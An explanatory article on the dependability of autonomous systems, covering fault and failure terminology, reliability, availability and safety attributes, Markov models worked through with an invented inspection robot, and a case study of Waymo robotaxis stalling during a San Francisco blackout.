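# Dependability attributes of autonomous systems and their formal description

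## What is dependability, and what makes a system autonomous?

Dependability is the justified trust that people, or other systems, can place in what a system does. The term covers several older and narrower qualities, such as reliability, availability and safety, which engineers call its attributes. The idea developed in computing. The first electronic computers, in the 1940s and 1950s, had such unreliable parts that their builders duplicated or triplicated them and compared the results, as Avižienis, Laprie and Randell recount in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*. A joint committee of two professional bodies began work on a common vocabulary in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, contains the best-known version of that vocabulary, with definitions broad enough to cover a single logic gate or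 a network of computers with human operators.

The running example is an invented inspection robot. It patrols an industrial plant, photographs forty gauges in about an hour, and sends the pictures to the control room. It plans its own routes, keeps clear of people, and recognises obstacles with a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training on example images. All numbers given for it are illustrative.

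*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to send a small robot on routine inspections through parts of a nuclear facility that contain radioactive material, which would reduce human inspectors' exposure to radiation. The proposed design includes a safety system that runs in parallel with the control system and is physically separate from it. The nuclear industry still uses little AI because developers find it hard to demonstrate that AI is safe for a specific operation.

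### Service, fault, error and failure

A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user may be a person or another system. The robot's users are the control-room staff who look at its photographs and the database program that reads pressures from them. The system's function is what it is intended to do, and a functional specification describes this in writing. Service is correct when it implements the function. A failure is the event in which service stops being correct, and the outage that follows lasts until correct service resumes.

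A system's intended function can differ from its written specification. Suppose the specification requires a robot to stay one metre away from people, and the robot complies by waiting in front of an emergency exit. The plant's managers would call this a failure even though the robot met its specification. Avižienis and colleagues would too, and they place the fault in the specification. They also concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable", and that people sometimes recognise one only by its consequences.

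An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A mistake in a robot's code for reversing, for example, is a dormant fault until the robot reverses, and becomes active when it produces an error. Many errors never reach the user, since a new sensor reading may overwrite the wrong value or a spare component may compensate for it.

The chain also repeats from one level to the next. When a camera delivers a frozen image, the camera has failed, and its failure is a fault for the navigation software that relies on it. Since every cause has a cause of its own, the chain could be traced back indefinitely. A fault is therefore defined only as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. In their earlier report, Avižienis and colleagues explain that the concept exists to stop this regress, and that a repair shop, a developer and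 a semiconductor physicist may each stop it at a different place.

Failures differ in kind as well as in cause. The robot may photograph the wrong gauge, or photograph the right one too late. The system may or may not alert its users to the failure. The consequences range from minor to catastrophic, and engineers call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. For the robot, this usually means having a safe stop, a condition in which it abandons the patrol and the risk of harm is acceptably low. It may be able to stop safely in a wide corridor, but not in front of the emergency exit.

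### Two definitions of dependability

The original definition of dependability is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be ...", and "justifiably" is its most important word. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and note that users may accept it unthinkingly, or even unwillingly if they have no alternative. Staff trust the robot in this sense if they rely on it because nobody reads the gauges by hand any more. Whether their trust is justified depends on the evidence for the robot's behaviour.

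Real systems fail, usually more than once, and the justified-trust definition leaves open when a failing system stops being dependable. A second definition supplies a criterion by defining dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The plant might accept one missing photograph a week but no injury to a worker during the robot's whole service life. A single missing photograph is then only a service failure, but if the robot exceeds those limits it has suffered a dependability failure, which is judged on its record over time. Somebody still has to choose the limits and defend them.

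The 2004 paper gives the alternative definition twice, once with "and more severe" and once with "or more severe". Only "or" makes sense, because with "and" a robot that lost half its photographs would remain dependable as long as no single loss was serious. Laprie also uses "or" in the lecture slides *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, and combines the two definitions into one, which requires service that users can justifiably trust and that is therefore free of unacceptably frequent or severe failures.

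Other definitions are still in use. *Dependable Connectivity for Industrial Wireless Communication Networks* (2026) describes dependability as "the ability to perform as and when required". This definition is shorter and easier to apply, but it omits the requirement that trust be justified. A robot with a serious dormant fault might perform as required for years by luck, and its owners would have no good grounds for trusting it next year.

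### The six attributes

The 2004 paper lists five attributes of dependability and adds confidentiality when security is also at issue; the earlier report counts all six together.

| Attribute | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | The robot is able to set off when the six o'clock patrol is due. |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | Having set off, it photographs all forty gauges without a failure. |
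| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | It does not crush a worker's foot or rupture a pipe. |
| Confidentiality | Absence of unauthorised disclosure of information | Its pictures of the plant do not reach outsiders. |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations to the system | Neither an intruder nor a failing disk corrupts its stored map. |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo repairs and modifications | A technician can replace the camera and load a new map between patrols. |

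A system can be available without being reliable. A robot that freezes for two seconds every hour is ready almost all the time, but it never completes an hour-long patrol without a failure. Safety differs from both, since a robot that never leaves its charging dock harms nobody but does no useful work. Engineers need numerical measures, which exist for several of these attributes, because faults are unavoidable and no system is totally available, reliable or safe.

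The attributes also interact. Availability, reliability and safety all depend on integrity, since a corrupted map can undermine all three, but a system can leak secrets even if nobody has altered it. Security combines confidentiality, integrity and availability. It means that authorised people can use the system and nobody else can read or change what it holds. Some attributes conflict. If the robot halts at every doubtful shadow, it becomes safer but less available, so its designers have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

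Engineers pursue all six attributes by four means: fault prevention stops faults from being introduced, fault tolerance keeps service correct despite them, fault removal finds and corrects them, and fault forecasting estimates how many remain and their likely effects. Dionysius Lardner described a form of fault tolerance in 1834, when he wrote about Charles Babbage's calculating engine and recommended that separate and independent computers (then people) repeat each calculation, preferably by different methods.

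### What counts as autonomous

An autonomous system selects actions towards a goal without step-by-step human command. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) similarly say that people tell the system what to achieve and the system works out how. They find no universal agreement on the term, but some consensus around three characteristics, which do not include high intelligence: independent decision-making, limited human intervention, and operation in complex and unpredictable environments.

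Definitions of autonomy differ on whether the environment must be unpredictable. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define a system as autonomous if it makes its own decisions and acts on them without outside supervision or control, whatever its environment. Leahy and colleagues also require the environment to be unpredictable. They call a robot on an assembly line automated, however clever it is, because the factory controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict every decision. By their test, the inspection robot might be merely automated in a sealed test hall and autonomous in a working plant, with no change to its software. This distinction matters for dependability because engineers could examine each decision in advance in the test hall, but they cannot list all the situations the robot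 will meet in the plant.

*Autonomous Systems* (2018) classes a thermostat as automated rather than autonomous because its explicit controller serves a fixed set of goals. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) similarly describes automation as following rules that people set in advance for all the inputs they anticipate.

Above that boundary, autonomy comes in degrees. Fisher and colleagues distinguish its level, which is how closely a person must supervise the system, from its scope, which is how much of the job the system handles by itself. A vacuum cleaner that also schedules its own cleaning has a wider scope than one that only steers around furniture. A person gives the inspection robot its list of gauges, but the robot chooses the order, the route and when to brake without anyone watching.

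### Fixed rules, planning and learning

Geffner (2010), in *The Model-based Approach to Autonomous Behavior*, distinguishes three approaches to determining an autonomous system's next action, according to whether the behaviour comes from a programmer, a model or experience.

A programmer who writes fixed rules decides in advance what the system should do. The robot has one such rule, which cuts power to the motors if the bumper touches anything. Rules like this are easy to read and check. But no programmer can foresee every contingency, so a system built only from rules tends to fail in situations nobody thought of.

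Planning starts from a model instead. In its simplest form, the model consists of a set of possible states, a starting state, some goal states, the actions available in each state, and a function that gives the result of each action. For the robot, a state could record which junction it occupies and which gauges it has photographed, and an action could be "drive from junction 4 to junction 5". The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state, preferably one that uses few resources. The search can be intractable in the worst case, although Geffner reports that by 2010 planners for models this simple were quickly solving problems with hundreds of actions and variables.

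A plan depends on the accuracy of its model. If the map shows a door as open but somebody has locked it, the robot cannot follow a route through that door and has to detect the problem and plan again. One remedy is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation, so that the robot acts on its current situation instead of following a fixed list of steps.

A learning algorithm fits behaviour to data. The data may be examples from a teacher, such as images that people have labelled "trolley" or "clear floor", or the system's own record of trial and error. Training can produce a policy directly, and *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) calls an agent that acts on such a policy, without a model and therefore without a plan, a "controller". In the inspection robot, training produces only the obstacle recogniser. Nobody wrote the rule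 that separates a trolley from a shadow, so an engineer cannot look for a mistake in a line of code. Farrell and colleagues describe a compromise between explicit symbolic reasoning, which is often more transparent and easier to verify, and machine learning, which typically scales better.

Designers seldom choose just one. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) is a textbook on integrating these functions. In one of Farrell and colleagues' case studies, an underwater vehicle interprets sonar with neural networks, while other software manages its plans and looks for obstacles along the pipe it is following. The inspection robot similarly combines a bumper rule, a route planner and a trained recogniser.

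### A dirty lens

Oil mist settles on the robot's camera overnight. The dirt is a fault, which stays dormant while the robot sits in its dock. On the morning patrol, the network receives a smeared image of a grey trolley in a dim corridor and classifies the trolley as clear floor. The fault is now active, and the robot's internal map contains an error because it marks an occupied space as free. The error has not yet caused any harm. If the next gauge were in the other direction, the error might disappear at the following map update without anyone noticing.

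The next gauge, however, lies straight ahead. The planner reads the map and returns the shortest route, which passes through the trolley. The planner has searched its model correctly, but the recogniser's failure has reached it as an external fault. The robot moves at one metre per second and needs 1.5 metres to stop. With a clean lens, the network recognises a trolley from six metres away, but this morning it does so only from less than one metre. The robot brakes too late and hits the trolley, and at that point its service has failed.

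The attributes affected depend on details that have little to do with the lens. The interrupted patrol is a loss of reliability in any case. The robot is unavailable until a technician has cleaned and checked it, and its maintainability determines how long that takes. The consequences are minor if the trolley is empty, but if it rolls into a worker and seriously injures her, safety is lost too, even though the fault, the error and the sequence of events inside the robot are the same.

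People at the plant may disagree about what the fault was. The technician blames the dirt, the developer blames training data with hardly any smeared images, and the operations manager blames the lack of scheduled lens cleaning. Each answer is defensible because a fault is whatever cause an investigator settles on, but the choice affects the remedy. The technician will want a shield over the lens, which is fault prevention. The developer will want to test the network on smeared images and retrain it, which is fault removal. Neither measure would help much against another cause of blurred pictures, such as steam, but a second sensor that does not depend on the camera might let the robot tolerate both dirt and steam.

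## How are reliability, availability, maintainability and safety expressed as numbers?

Whether a plant can tolerate failures like the trolley collision depends on how often they happen, how long each one keeps the robot out of service, and how many injure somebody. Engineers measure these separately but can derive all the measures from one small model of a system that fails and returns to service.

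Let T be the time from the moment the robot starts work to its first failure. Nobody knows T in advance, so the model treats it as random. Reliability is then a function of time:

R(t) = P(T > t)

Reliability, R(t), is the probability that the robot works from time 0 to time t without a failure. *Formal Dependability Modeling and Analysis* (Ahmed, Hasan and Tahar, 2016) includes "under certain conditions" in its definition, so an engineer who measured R(t) in clean air cannot assume the same value in oil mist.

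The failure rate λ(t) is the chance that a robot that has worked until time t fails in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval. In symbols, λ(t) = −R′(t)/R(t). The mean time to failure is the average of T, which equals the area under R(t) from zero to infinity.

Two more measures account for repair. Maintainability, M(t), is the probability that a technician finishes the repair within time t of the failure. *Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems* (Karlsson, 2012) defines availability, A(t), as the probability that a system is working at time t, regardless of how often it has failed and recovered before then. In the models below, A(t) settles to a constant, the long-run availability, which is also the share of time that the robot works.

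### From two states to a formula

A Markov model consists of a set of states and a rate for each possible move between them. The next move depends only on the current state, and the system's earlier history has no effect. The smallest useful model has two states, Working and Failed, and a constant failure rate λ. Over a short time Δt, a working robot fails with a probability of about λΔt, so

R(t + Δt) ≈ R(t)(1 − λΔt).

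Subtracting R(t) from both sides, dividing by Δt and letting Δt shrink to zero gives R′(t) = −λR(t). The only function that starts at 1 and satisfies this equation is

R(t) = exp(−λt).

The mean time to failure is the area under this curve, which is 1/λ. Lecture slides from the University of Piraeus derive the same formula by multiplying a vector of state probabilities by a matrix of transition probabilities, a method that extends more easily to models with many states.

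For availability, the model needs an arrow back from Failed to Working. Dubrova, in *Design of Fault Tolerant Systems*, draws both versions, and the arrow is the only difference between them. Let repairs finish at a constant rate μ. By the same argument as before, M(t) = 1 − exp(−μt), and the average repair takes 1/μ. The probability of working now falls through failures and rises through repairs:

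A′(t) = −λA(t) + μ(1 − A(t)).

In the long run A(t) stops changing, so the two terms cancel and λA = μ(1 − A). Solving for A gives the long-run availability,

A = μ/(λ + μ).

If a robot starts in working order, its availability falls from 1 towards the steady-state value μ/(λ + μ), following A(t) = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] exp(−(λ + μ)t).

If the inspection robot has a failure rate λ = 0.01 per hour and a repair rate μ = 0.5 per hour, its mean time to failure is 100 hours and its mean repair time is 2 hours. Its long-run availability is 0.5/0.51, or 0.980. The probability that it runs for 100 hours without failing is exp(−1), or 0.368, so nearly two times in three it fails before reaching its mean time to failure. Half the time it fails within 69 hours. The probability that it completes a one-hour patrol without failing is 0.990.

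Availability can depend as much on the repair rate as on the failure rate. With μ = 0.5, a technician finishes 63% of repairs within two hours and 98% within an eight-hour shift. If the robot worked in a radioactive area where the average repair took a day, availability would drop to 100/124, or 0.806, even though the robot would fail no more often while working. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda et al., 2019) lists limited and slow outside support for repair among the traits that make such systems hard to keep reliable.

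Ahmed and colleagues write that availability is directly proportional to reliability if maintainability stays the same. In the two-state model, availability rises less than proportionally. Halving λ doubles the robot's mean time to failure but raises its availability only from 0.980 to 0.990, because the robot was already working most of the time.

### A third state for dangerous failures

The two-state model treats all failures the same, but a measure of safety has to separate harmful failures from harmless ones. According to course slides from UMass Dartmouth (2022), engineers can do this by splitting the failed state into "failed safe" and "failed unsafe", and they must define the two states separately for each application.

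For the robot, the harmless state is the safe stop. The robot enters the other state, Unsafe, when it drives on with a fault it has not detected. The model has no transition out of Unsafe, because a later repair would not undo an injury. Detection coverage, c, is the probability that the robot detects a fault in time to respond safely. The robot therefore moves from Working to the safe stop at rate cλ and to Unsafe at rate (1 − c)λ, and it returns from the safe stop to Working at rate μ. Entering either the safe stop or Unsafe ends the patrol, so the failure rate is still λ.

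Coverage has a large effect in practice. According to *Hybrid reliability modeling of fault-tolerant computer systems*, designers can add enough spare parts that systems rarely run out of them, so the major cause of failure is the inability to detect, isolate and work around faults.

Teaching materials differ in how they quantify safety. UMass Dartmouth's slides define it as the probability that a safe action follows a failure, which is c in this model. Slides from the University of Pisa define it as a function of time, S(t), the probability that the system either works correctly or has stopped in a way that causes no harm. Without repair, the robot fails once and stays in the resulting state, so S(t) = c + (1 − c)exp(−λt), which falls from 1 towards c, and the two definitions converge. With repair, every return to work brings another chance of an undetected fault, so S(t) eventually falls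 towards zero. S(t) is therefore the more informative measure for a robot that technicians repeatedly return to work.

If c = 0.99 and we ignore the Unsafe state at first, stops begin at a rate of cλ = 0.0099 per working hour and end at a rate of 0.5 per hour, so the robot works 0.5/(0.5 + 0.0099) = 98.1% of the time. Undetected faults arrive at a rate of (1 − c)λ = 0.0001 per working hour, or about 0.000098 per elapsed hour. The probability of avoiding a dangerous failure for 1,000 hours is therefore about exp(−0.098), or 0.907.

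The share of time is an approximation that describes the robot before any dangerous failure. The exact long-run share is zero, because the robot eventually enters the Unsafe state and stays there. The approximation works well here because the split between working and stopped time settles within hours, whereas a dangerous failure takes about 10,200 hours to occur on average. An exact solution of the three-state equations also gives 0.907.

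Suppose the developer installs a more cautious detector. It raises coverage to 0.999, but it also stops the robot 0.05 times per working hour when nothing is wrong. The robot then stops 0.00999 + 0.05 = 0.05999 times per working hour. If a technician needs as long to clear a false stop as a real one, the working share is 0.5/0.55999 = 0.893. Undetected faults occur at a rate of 0.00001 per working hour, so the probability of 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure is about exp(−0.0089), or 0.991.

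| | First detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detection coverage c | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| False stops per working hour | 0 | 0.05 |
| Share of time working, before any dangerous failure | 98.1% | 89.3% |
| Chance of completing a one-hour patrol | 0.990 | 0.942 |
| Chance of no dangerous failure in 1,000 hours | 0.907 | 0.991 |

The plant loses about 88 working hours in every thousand, and the chance of a dangerous failure over those thousand hours falls from 9.3% to 0.9%. Nearly all the improvement comes from better detection, but a small part comes from the robot working less, so a fair comparison divides dangerous failures by working hours.

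Even the cautious robot is not very safe by industrial standards. Teaching notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, list four safety integrity levels for grading equipment that performs a safety function. For equipment in frequent use, the lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and the highest fewer than one per 100 million. With the first detector, the robot has one dangerous failure per 10,000 working hours, far too many for any level, and the cautious detector only brings it to the limit of the lowest level.

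Those levels use a slightly different definition of danger. In NTNU's notes, a dangerous failure is one that leaves a device unable to perform its safety function, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using Markov* therefore has separate states for detected and undetected dangerous faults, and the device can return to work from both. This model would suit the robot's bumper switch, which could be broken for weeks without doing harm until the robot touched somebody. The share of time the switch spends in the two faulty states is the probability that it fails when needed.

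### The robotaxis that waited for an answer

The working time lost to a false stop depends on how quickly somebody can end it. If a remote operator could look through the cautious robot's camera and clear each false stop in six minutes on average, the robot would work 97.6% of the time instead of 89.3%, and its safety would be almost the same.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies on this kind of help. Its driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes these checks to "an abundance of caution" during the company's early deployment. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests at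 once that a backlog formed. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on.

According to a timeline Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission, signals began to go dark around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo adds that ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour caused some of these stops, so the total overstates the effect of the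 dark signals.

In the robot model, each robot returns to work at its own rate, however many others are waiting. Waymo's cars shared a pool of remote staff, so the rise in requests also lengthened each wait. Suppose the plant has 100 inspection robots and one operator, who takes six minutes to clear each false stop. If each robot makes 0.05 false stops per working hour, about 99 robots are working at any time, ignoring real faults. If steam then raises the rate tenfold, 95 would still be working if each robot had a separate operator. A single operator can clear only ten stops an hour, so the number of working robots falls to 20, which together make ten false stops an hour, while the other 80 wait.

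Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). This fits the timeline, since the cars handled the dark signals until the requests piled up. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that the cars send fewer requests.

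Not all of the stops were harmless. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The agency says its records cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Delaying an ambulance can be fatal, so a car that halts in a traffic lane has not necessarily reached a safe stop, and a model that counts every halt as safe will overestimate S(t). Neither of Waymo's accounts estimates how many collisions the confirmation checks prevented, so it is not known whether the checks prevented more harm than they caused.

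### Where constant rates mislead

The formula exp(−λt) implies that a robot that has run for 500 hours is as likely to survive the next hour as a new one. For hardware, this is true at best in the middle of its life. Engineers traditionally draw the failure rate as a bathtub-shaped curve, high at first while manufacturing defects show up, then flat, then rising as parts wear out. Jenihhin and colleagues doubt that this curve can still be assumed and recommend monitoring a system's condition throughout its life instead.

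Software does not wear out, but fails when particular situations trigger a failure. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo recalled its software because some cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The rate of such a failure depends on how often a car meets a stopped school bus, which is perhaps several times on a weekday morning and never on a Sunday.

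A failure rate averaged over such situations can be correct but useless for prediction. Suppose the robot patrols every hour around the clock and steam crosses its route on one day in a hundred. If it fails on every patrol that day and only then, it still fails on one patrol in a hundred. The constant-rate formula puts the probability of four days without a failure at exp(−0.96), or 0.383, but the true probability is 0.99⁴, or 0.961. For a steamy day, the formula gives 0.787, but the true probability is zero. Restarting the robot after each failure clears the error but leaves the design fault in place, whereas the model assumes that each repair gives the robot a fresh start.

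After the power cut, Waymo updated how its whole fleet handles dark signals, so December's stops are poor evidence of how often the updated cars will stop in the next blackout. An update may lower λ or raise it, and estimating the new value takes new data. Other triggers also remain after an update removes one. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026, this time because several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm.

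Both episodes involved many cars at once, which undermines calculations that treat failures as independent. Ahmed and colleagues give the usual formula for components in parallel, where one working component is enough. The probability that all the components fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities. If the robot's camera and a second sensor each miss an obstacle on one patrol in a hundred, then by this formula both will miss it on one patrol in 10,000. But if half of the camera's misses come from steam that also blinds the other sensor, both miss the obstacle on about one patrol in 200, fifty times as often. Cars can also cause one another's failures. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, noted that some robotaxis in the power cut were blocking others, so particular cars could have to be moved first to clear the jam. A model with a separate λ and μ for each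 car cannot represent this dependence between cars.

### Checking the models by computer

An engineer can solve a Markov model with three states by hand. Realistic models need a state for each combination of working and failed components, so ten components give 1,024 states and thirty give more than a billion. *Techniques for Modeling the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Butler and Johnson, 1995) is a NASA reference publication on the Markov approach. Researchers have since started using two kinds of software that check such calculations mathematically.

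A probabilistic model checker automatically answers a question about a Markov model, usually written as a formula in temporal logic. In their survey, Ahmed and colleagues report that researchers had used the model checker PRISM to analyse hospital data systems, disk storage, triplicated processors with majority voting, and the reliability and availability of a satellite. Model checking is limited by the number of states, which grows exponentially with the size of the system.

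A theorem prover checks a proof line by line while a person guides it, and the result can hold for every value of λ. By 2016, researchers had used the prover HOL4 to verify the formulas for components in series and in parallel, and had applied them to an oil and gas pipeline. They had also verified formulas for fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine into a system failure, and applied them to a satellite's solar array. HOL4 and another prover, Isabelle/HOL, each contained a theory of Markov chains, but nobody had used either theory for reliability analysis.

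Such methods prove properties of a model of the system, so Ahmed and colleagues go too far in calling the result an "irrefutable proof" that the system itself meets its requirements. A theorem prover can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a robot with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.5 has a long-run availability of 0.980, but it cannot show whether steam will raise the real failure rate to ten times λ next week.

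## What do these attributes mean for a system that chooses its own actions?

The Markov models assume that the robot's possible states have already been sorted into working and failed. This is usually easy for a pump or a disk drive, because engineers know what the device should do in every situation it will meet. An autonomous system chooses actions that its engineers did not list beforehand, in surroundings they did not fully describe, so its failures and recoveries are harder to identify.

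### Harm without a broken part

Suppose the plant keeps solvent in a room entered through two doors in a row, and the vapour stays inside only while at least one of them is shut. Both doors open automatically for the robot. A gauge hangs between them, and the robot stops there for a minute to get a sharp picture of it, which holds both doors open. Vapour drifts into the corridor and makes a worker ill. The camera, the map, the planner and the doors all worked as their designers intended. Workers know that they must not hold both doors open, so nobody thought to write the rule down for the robot.

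The fault lies in the specification, as it did when the robot waited in front of the emergency exit. No component's failure rate covers it, so a fault tree built from component failures would leave it out. *Dependability of Autonomous Mobile Systems* (Rüdiger, Wagner and Badreddin, 2008) makes the general point that a system might not do what its users expect even if the probability of a fault were zero, because a fault model contains no requirements on how the system should behave over time.

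Better requirements would help, but they are hard to complete. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) observes that most conventional processes assume engineers can state the requirements completely and precisely before the system goes into operation. A planner undermines this assumption because it searches through far more combinations of actions than its designers could review.

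A planner can also make a bad decision without containing a programming mistake. In *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, Lussier, Chatila and colleagues name three properties that a decision procedure should have. A procedure is sound if its conclusions are true under its assumptions, complete if it eventually finds every true conclusion, and tractable if the time and memory it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Many planning problems are not tractable, so designers give up some soundness or completeness for speed. The resulting planner may miss the only route that avoids the solvent room. Lussier and colleagues say fault tolerance should deal with these compromises as well as ordinary faults.

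People may also judge the outcome more harshly when an autonomous system causes it. Jenihhin and colleagues list lower tolerance of unsafe behaviour than for human-operated systems among the characteristics of autonomous systems. The plant's managers might forgive a tired worker for propping both doors open but withdraw the robot after one such incident.

### Coping with the surroundings

A reliability claim holds only for its stated operating conditions, and a robot that works well in one building may fail in another. Engineers use the terms fault tolerance, robustness and resilience for a system's ability to cope when conditions get worse, but they disagree about how to distinguish them.

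Robustness is the least settled of these terms. Lussier and colleagues cite a collection of seventeen definitions at the Santa Fe Institute and sort them by what the system has to tolerate: any situation, any adverse situation, only the adverse situations in its specification, or only those beyond it. For autonomous systems, they recommend defining robustness more narrowly, as correct service in adverse situations that come from uncertain surroundings, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change in the light. They reserve the term fault tolerance for correct service despite faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a broken sensor or a software fault.

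Lussier and colleagues concede that the boundary between faults in the system and conditions in its surroundings is unclear at the sensors. Oil mist on the inspection robot's lens is a fault in the robot, while steam in the corridor is part of the surroundings, but both may blur the picture in the same way. A spare camera of the same kind would help only with the oily lens.

Farrell and colleagues include both cases in robustness, which they define as the system's ability to keep functioning, perhaps at a lower level, after a hardware or software fault or an incorrect input. Chance and colleagues also include how easily people can maintain or modify the system. By that definition, a robot becomes more robust when technicians can upgrade it faster, even if steam blinds it as often as before. The narrower definition is more useful to an engineer because it separates tests that break parts of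 the robot from tests that change the plant around it.

Robustness can also be defined exactly. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) considers a system C that guarantees a property P in a modelled environment E. It defines the robustness of C, written Δ, as the largest set of deviations from E under which P still holds. A deviation might be an operator's mistake or a lost message. Suppose P is that the robot never enters a doorway while the door is closing. If P still holds when one message from the door is lost, but not when two in a row are lost, the first deviation is in Δ and the second is not.

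Two designs that both satisfy P in the modelled environment can still differ in Δ, so engineers can use Δ to compare them. If one robot tolerates lost messages but not slow doors, and another does the opposite, neither set contains the other. Someone then has to judge which deviation is more likely or more harmful in the plant.

Resilience concerns change over a longer period. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the usual definition as "the persistence of service that can justifiably be trusted when facing changes", which Dacier attributes to Laprie. The changes may be unexpected failures, attacks, heavier loads or new operating conditions. The white paper uses the word as a synonym for fault tolerance, although it notes that this is not the usual meaning. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (2019) distinguishes resilience by design, which lets a system withstand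 a large set of measurable disturbances, from resilience by reaction, which lets it recover quickly after a disturbance has caused a failure.

In these terms, the inspection robot is fault-tolerant if it finishes its patrol after one camera fails, and robust if it finishes despite steam. Resilience is harder to show. If the plant rebuilds half its corridors and buys quieter forklifts, the robot may still patrol without trouble, but its owners need new evidence before their trust in it is justified again.

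### Replanning as a form of repair

Maintainability traditionally depends on a technician, but an autonomous system can do some of the repair itself. If a task fails, the software that supervises the plan can try an alternative task. Lussier and colleagues describe two further options for when that fails too. In plan repair, the planner keeps what it can of the old plan and backtracks to remove failed or impossible actions. In replanning, the system stops, moves to a safe state if necessary, and makes a new plan from its current situation and remaining objectives. After a hardware fault, diagnosis software may also transfer the work of a broken component to another.

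These recoveries are so much faster than human repair that an average over both can mislead. Suppose nine in ten of the robot's interruptions end after thirty seconds of replanning, and the rest need a technician for an average of two hours. The mean interruption then lasts about twelve and a half minutes. A model with a constant repair rate fitted to that mean predicts that 8% of interruptions end within a minute, but 90% do.

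Replanning also depends on the planner, which may be faulty. According to *Fault tolerant planning*, formal verification and intensive testing cannot guarantee that developers remove every fault from a robot's decision-making software. If the map shows a staircase as a ramp, the robot may plan another route over the staircase after its first attempt fails. Lussier and colleagues explain that tolerating design faults requires redundant elements with different designs. For the robot, this could mean a second planner with a map from another source.

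### When there is no safe stop

The inspection robot can usually brake and wait for help, but a drone in flight falls if it switches off its motors. One case study by Farrell and colleagues concerns drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning and the drone may lose its signal. The project concentrated on an autonomous return-to-home function, which makes the drone retrace its path and land after a failure. On the way back, it could still fly too close to a surface or hit something, and in the worst case cause a fire or an explosion.

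The drone's safety therefore depends on its reliability for as long as it takes to land. If the remaining equipment fails at a rate of 0.1 per hour after a first fault, and the drone needs three minutes to return and land, the chance of a second failure on the way is 0.5%. The inspection robot, braking evenly from one metre per second over 1.5 metres, stops in three seconds, so its chance at the same rate is about 0.008%. With a detection coverage of 0.99, the robot therefore responds safely with a probability of about 0.99. The drone must detect the fault and then complete the landing, which has a probability of about 0.99 × 0.995, or 0.985.

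Rankings of dependability may not fit every autonomous system. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes a European robotics roadmap that grades dependability from 0 to 7. Failing safe is level 2, recovery from failure is level 3, and graceful degradation, in which a system continues with reduced performance, is level 4. A drone cannot reach these levels in order, because to fail safely (level 2) it has to keep flying with reduced performance (level 4).

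### Competing lists of attributes

These difficulties have led several groups to propose lists of attributes that differ from the original six. ISO/IEC 25010:2023, an international standard on software quality, lists nine top-level characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Availability, integrity and confidentiality are not among them. Farrell and colleagues argue that autonomous systems need further qualities, and add privacy, robustness, trustworthiness, sustainability, ethics (together with responsibility and accountability), social and cultural norms, and transparency.

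LENS, a framework for evaluating autonomous systems, rates eight capabilities by level. The table groups the entries by the concern each is closest to, although several could fit more than one row.

| Concern | ISO/IEC 25010:2023 | Added by Farrell and colleagues | LENS capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Safety | Ethics, responsibility and accountability | Interaction, which includes the safety of contact with people |
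| Faults and surprises | Reliability | Robustness | Dependability |
| Later changes | Maintainability, flexibility | None | Configurability, adaptability |
| Intruders and secrets | Security | Privacy | None |
| People's understanding of the system | Interaction capability | Transparency | Explainability |
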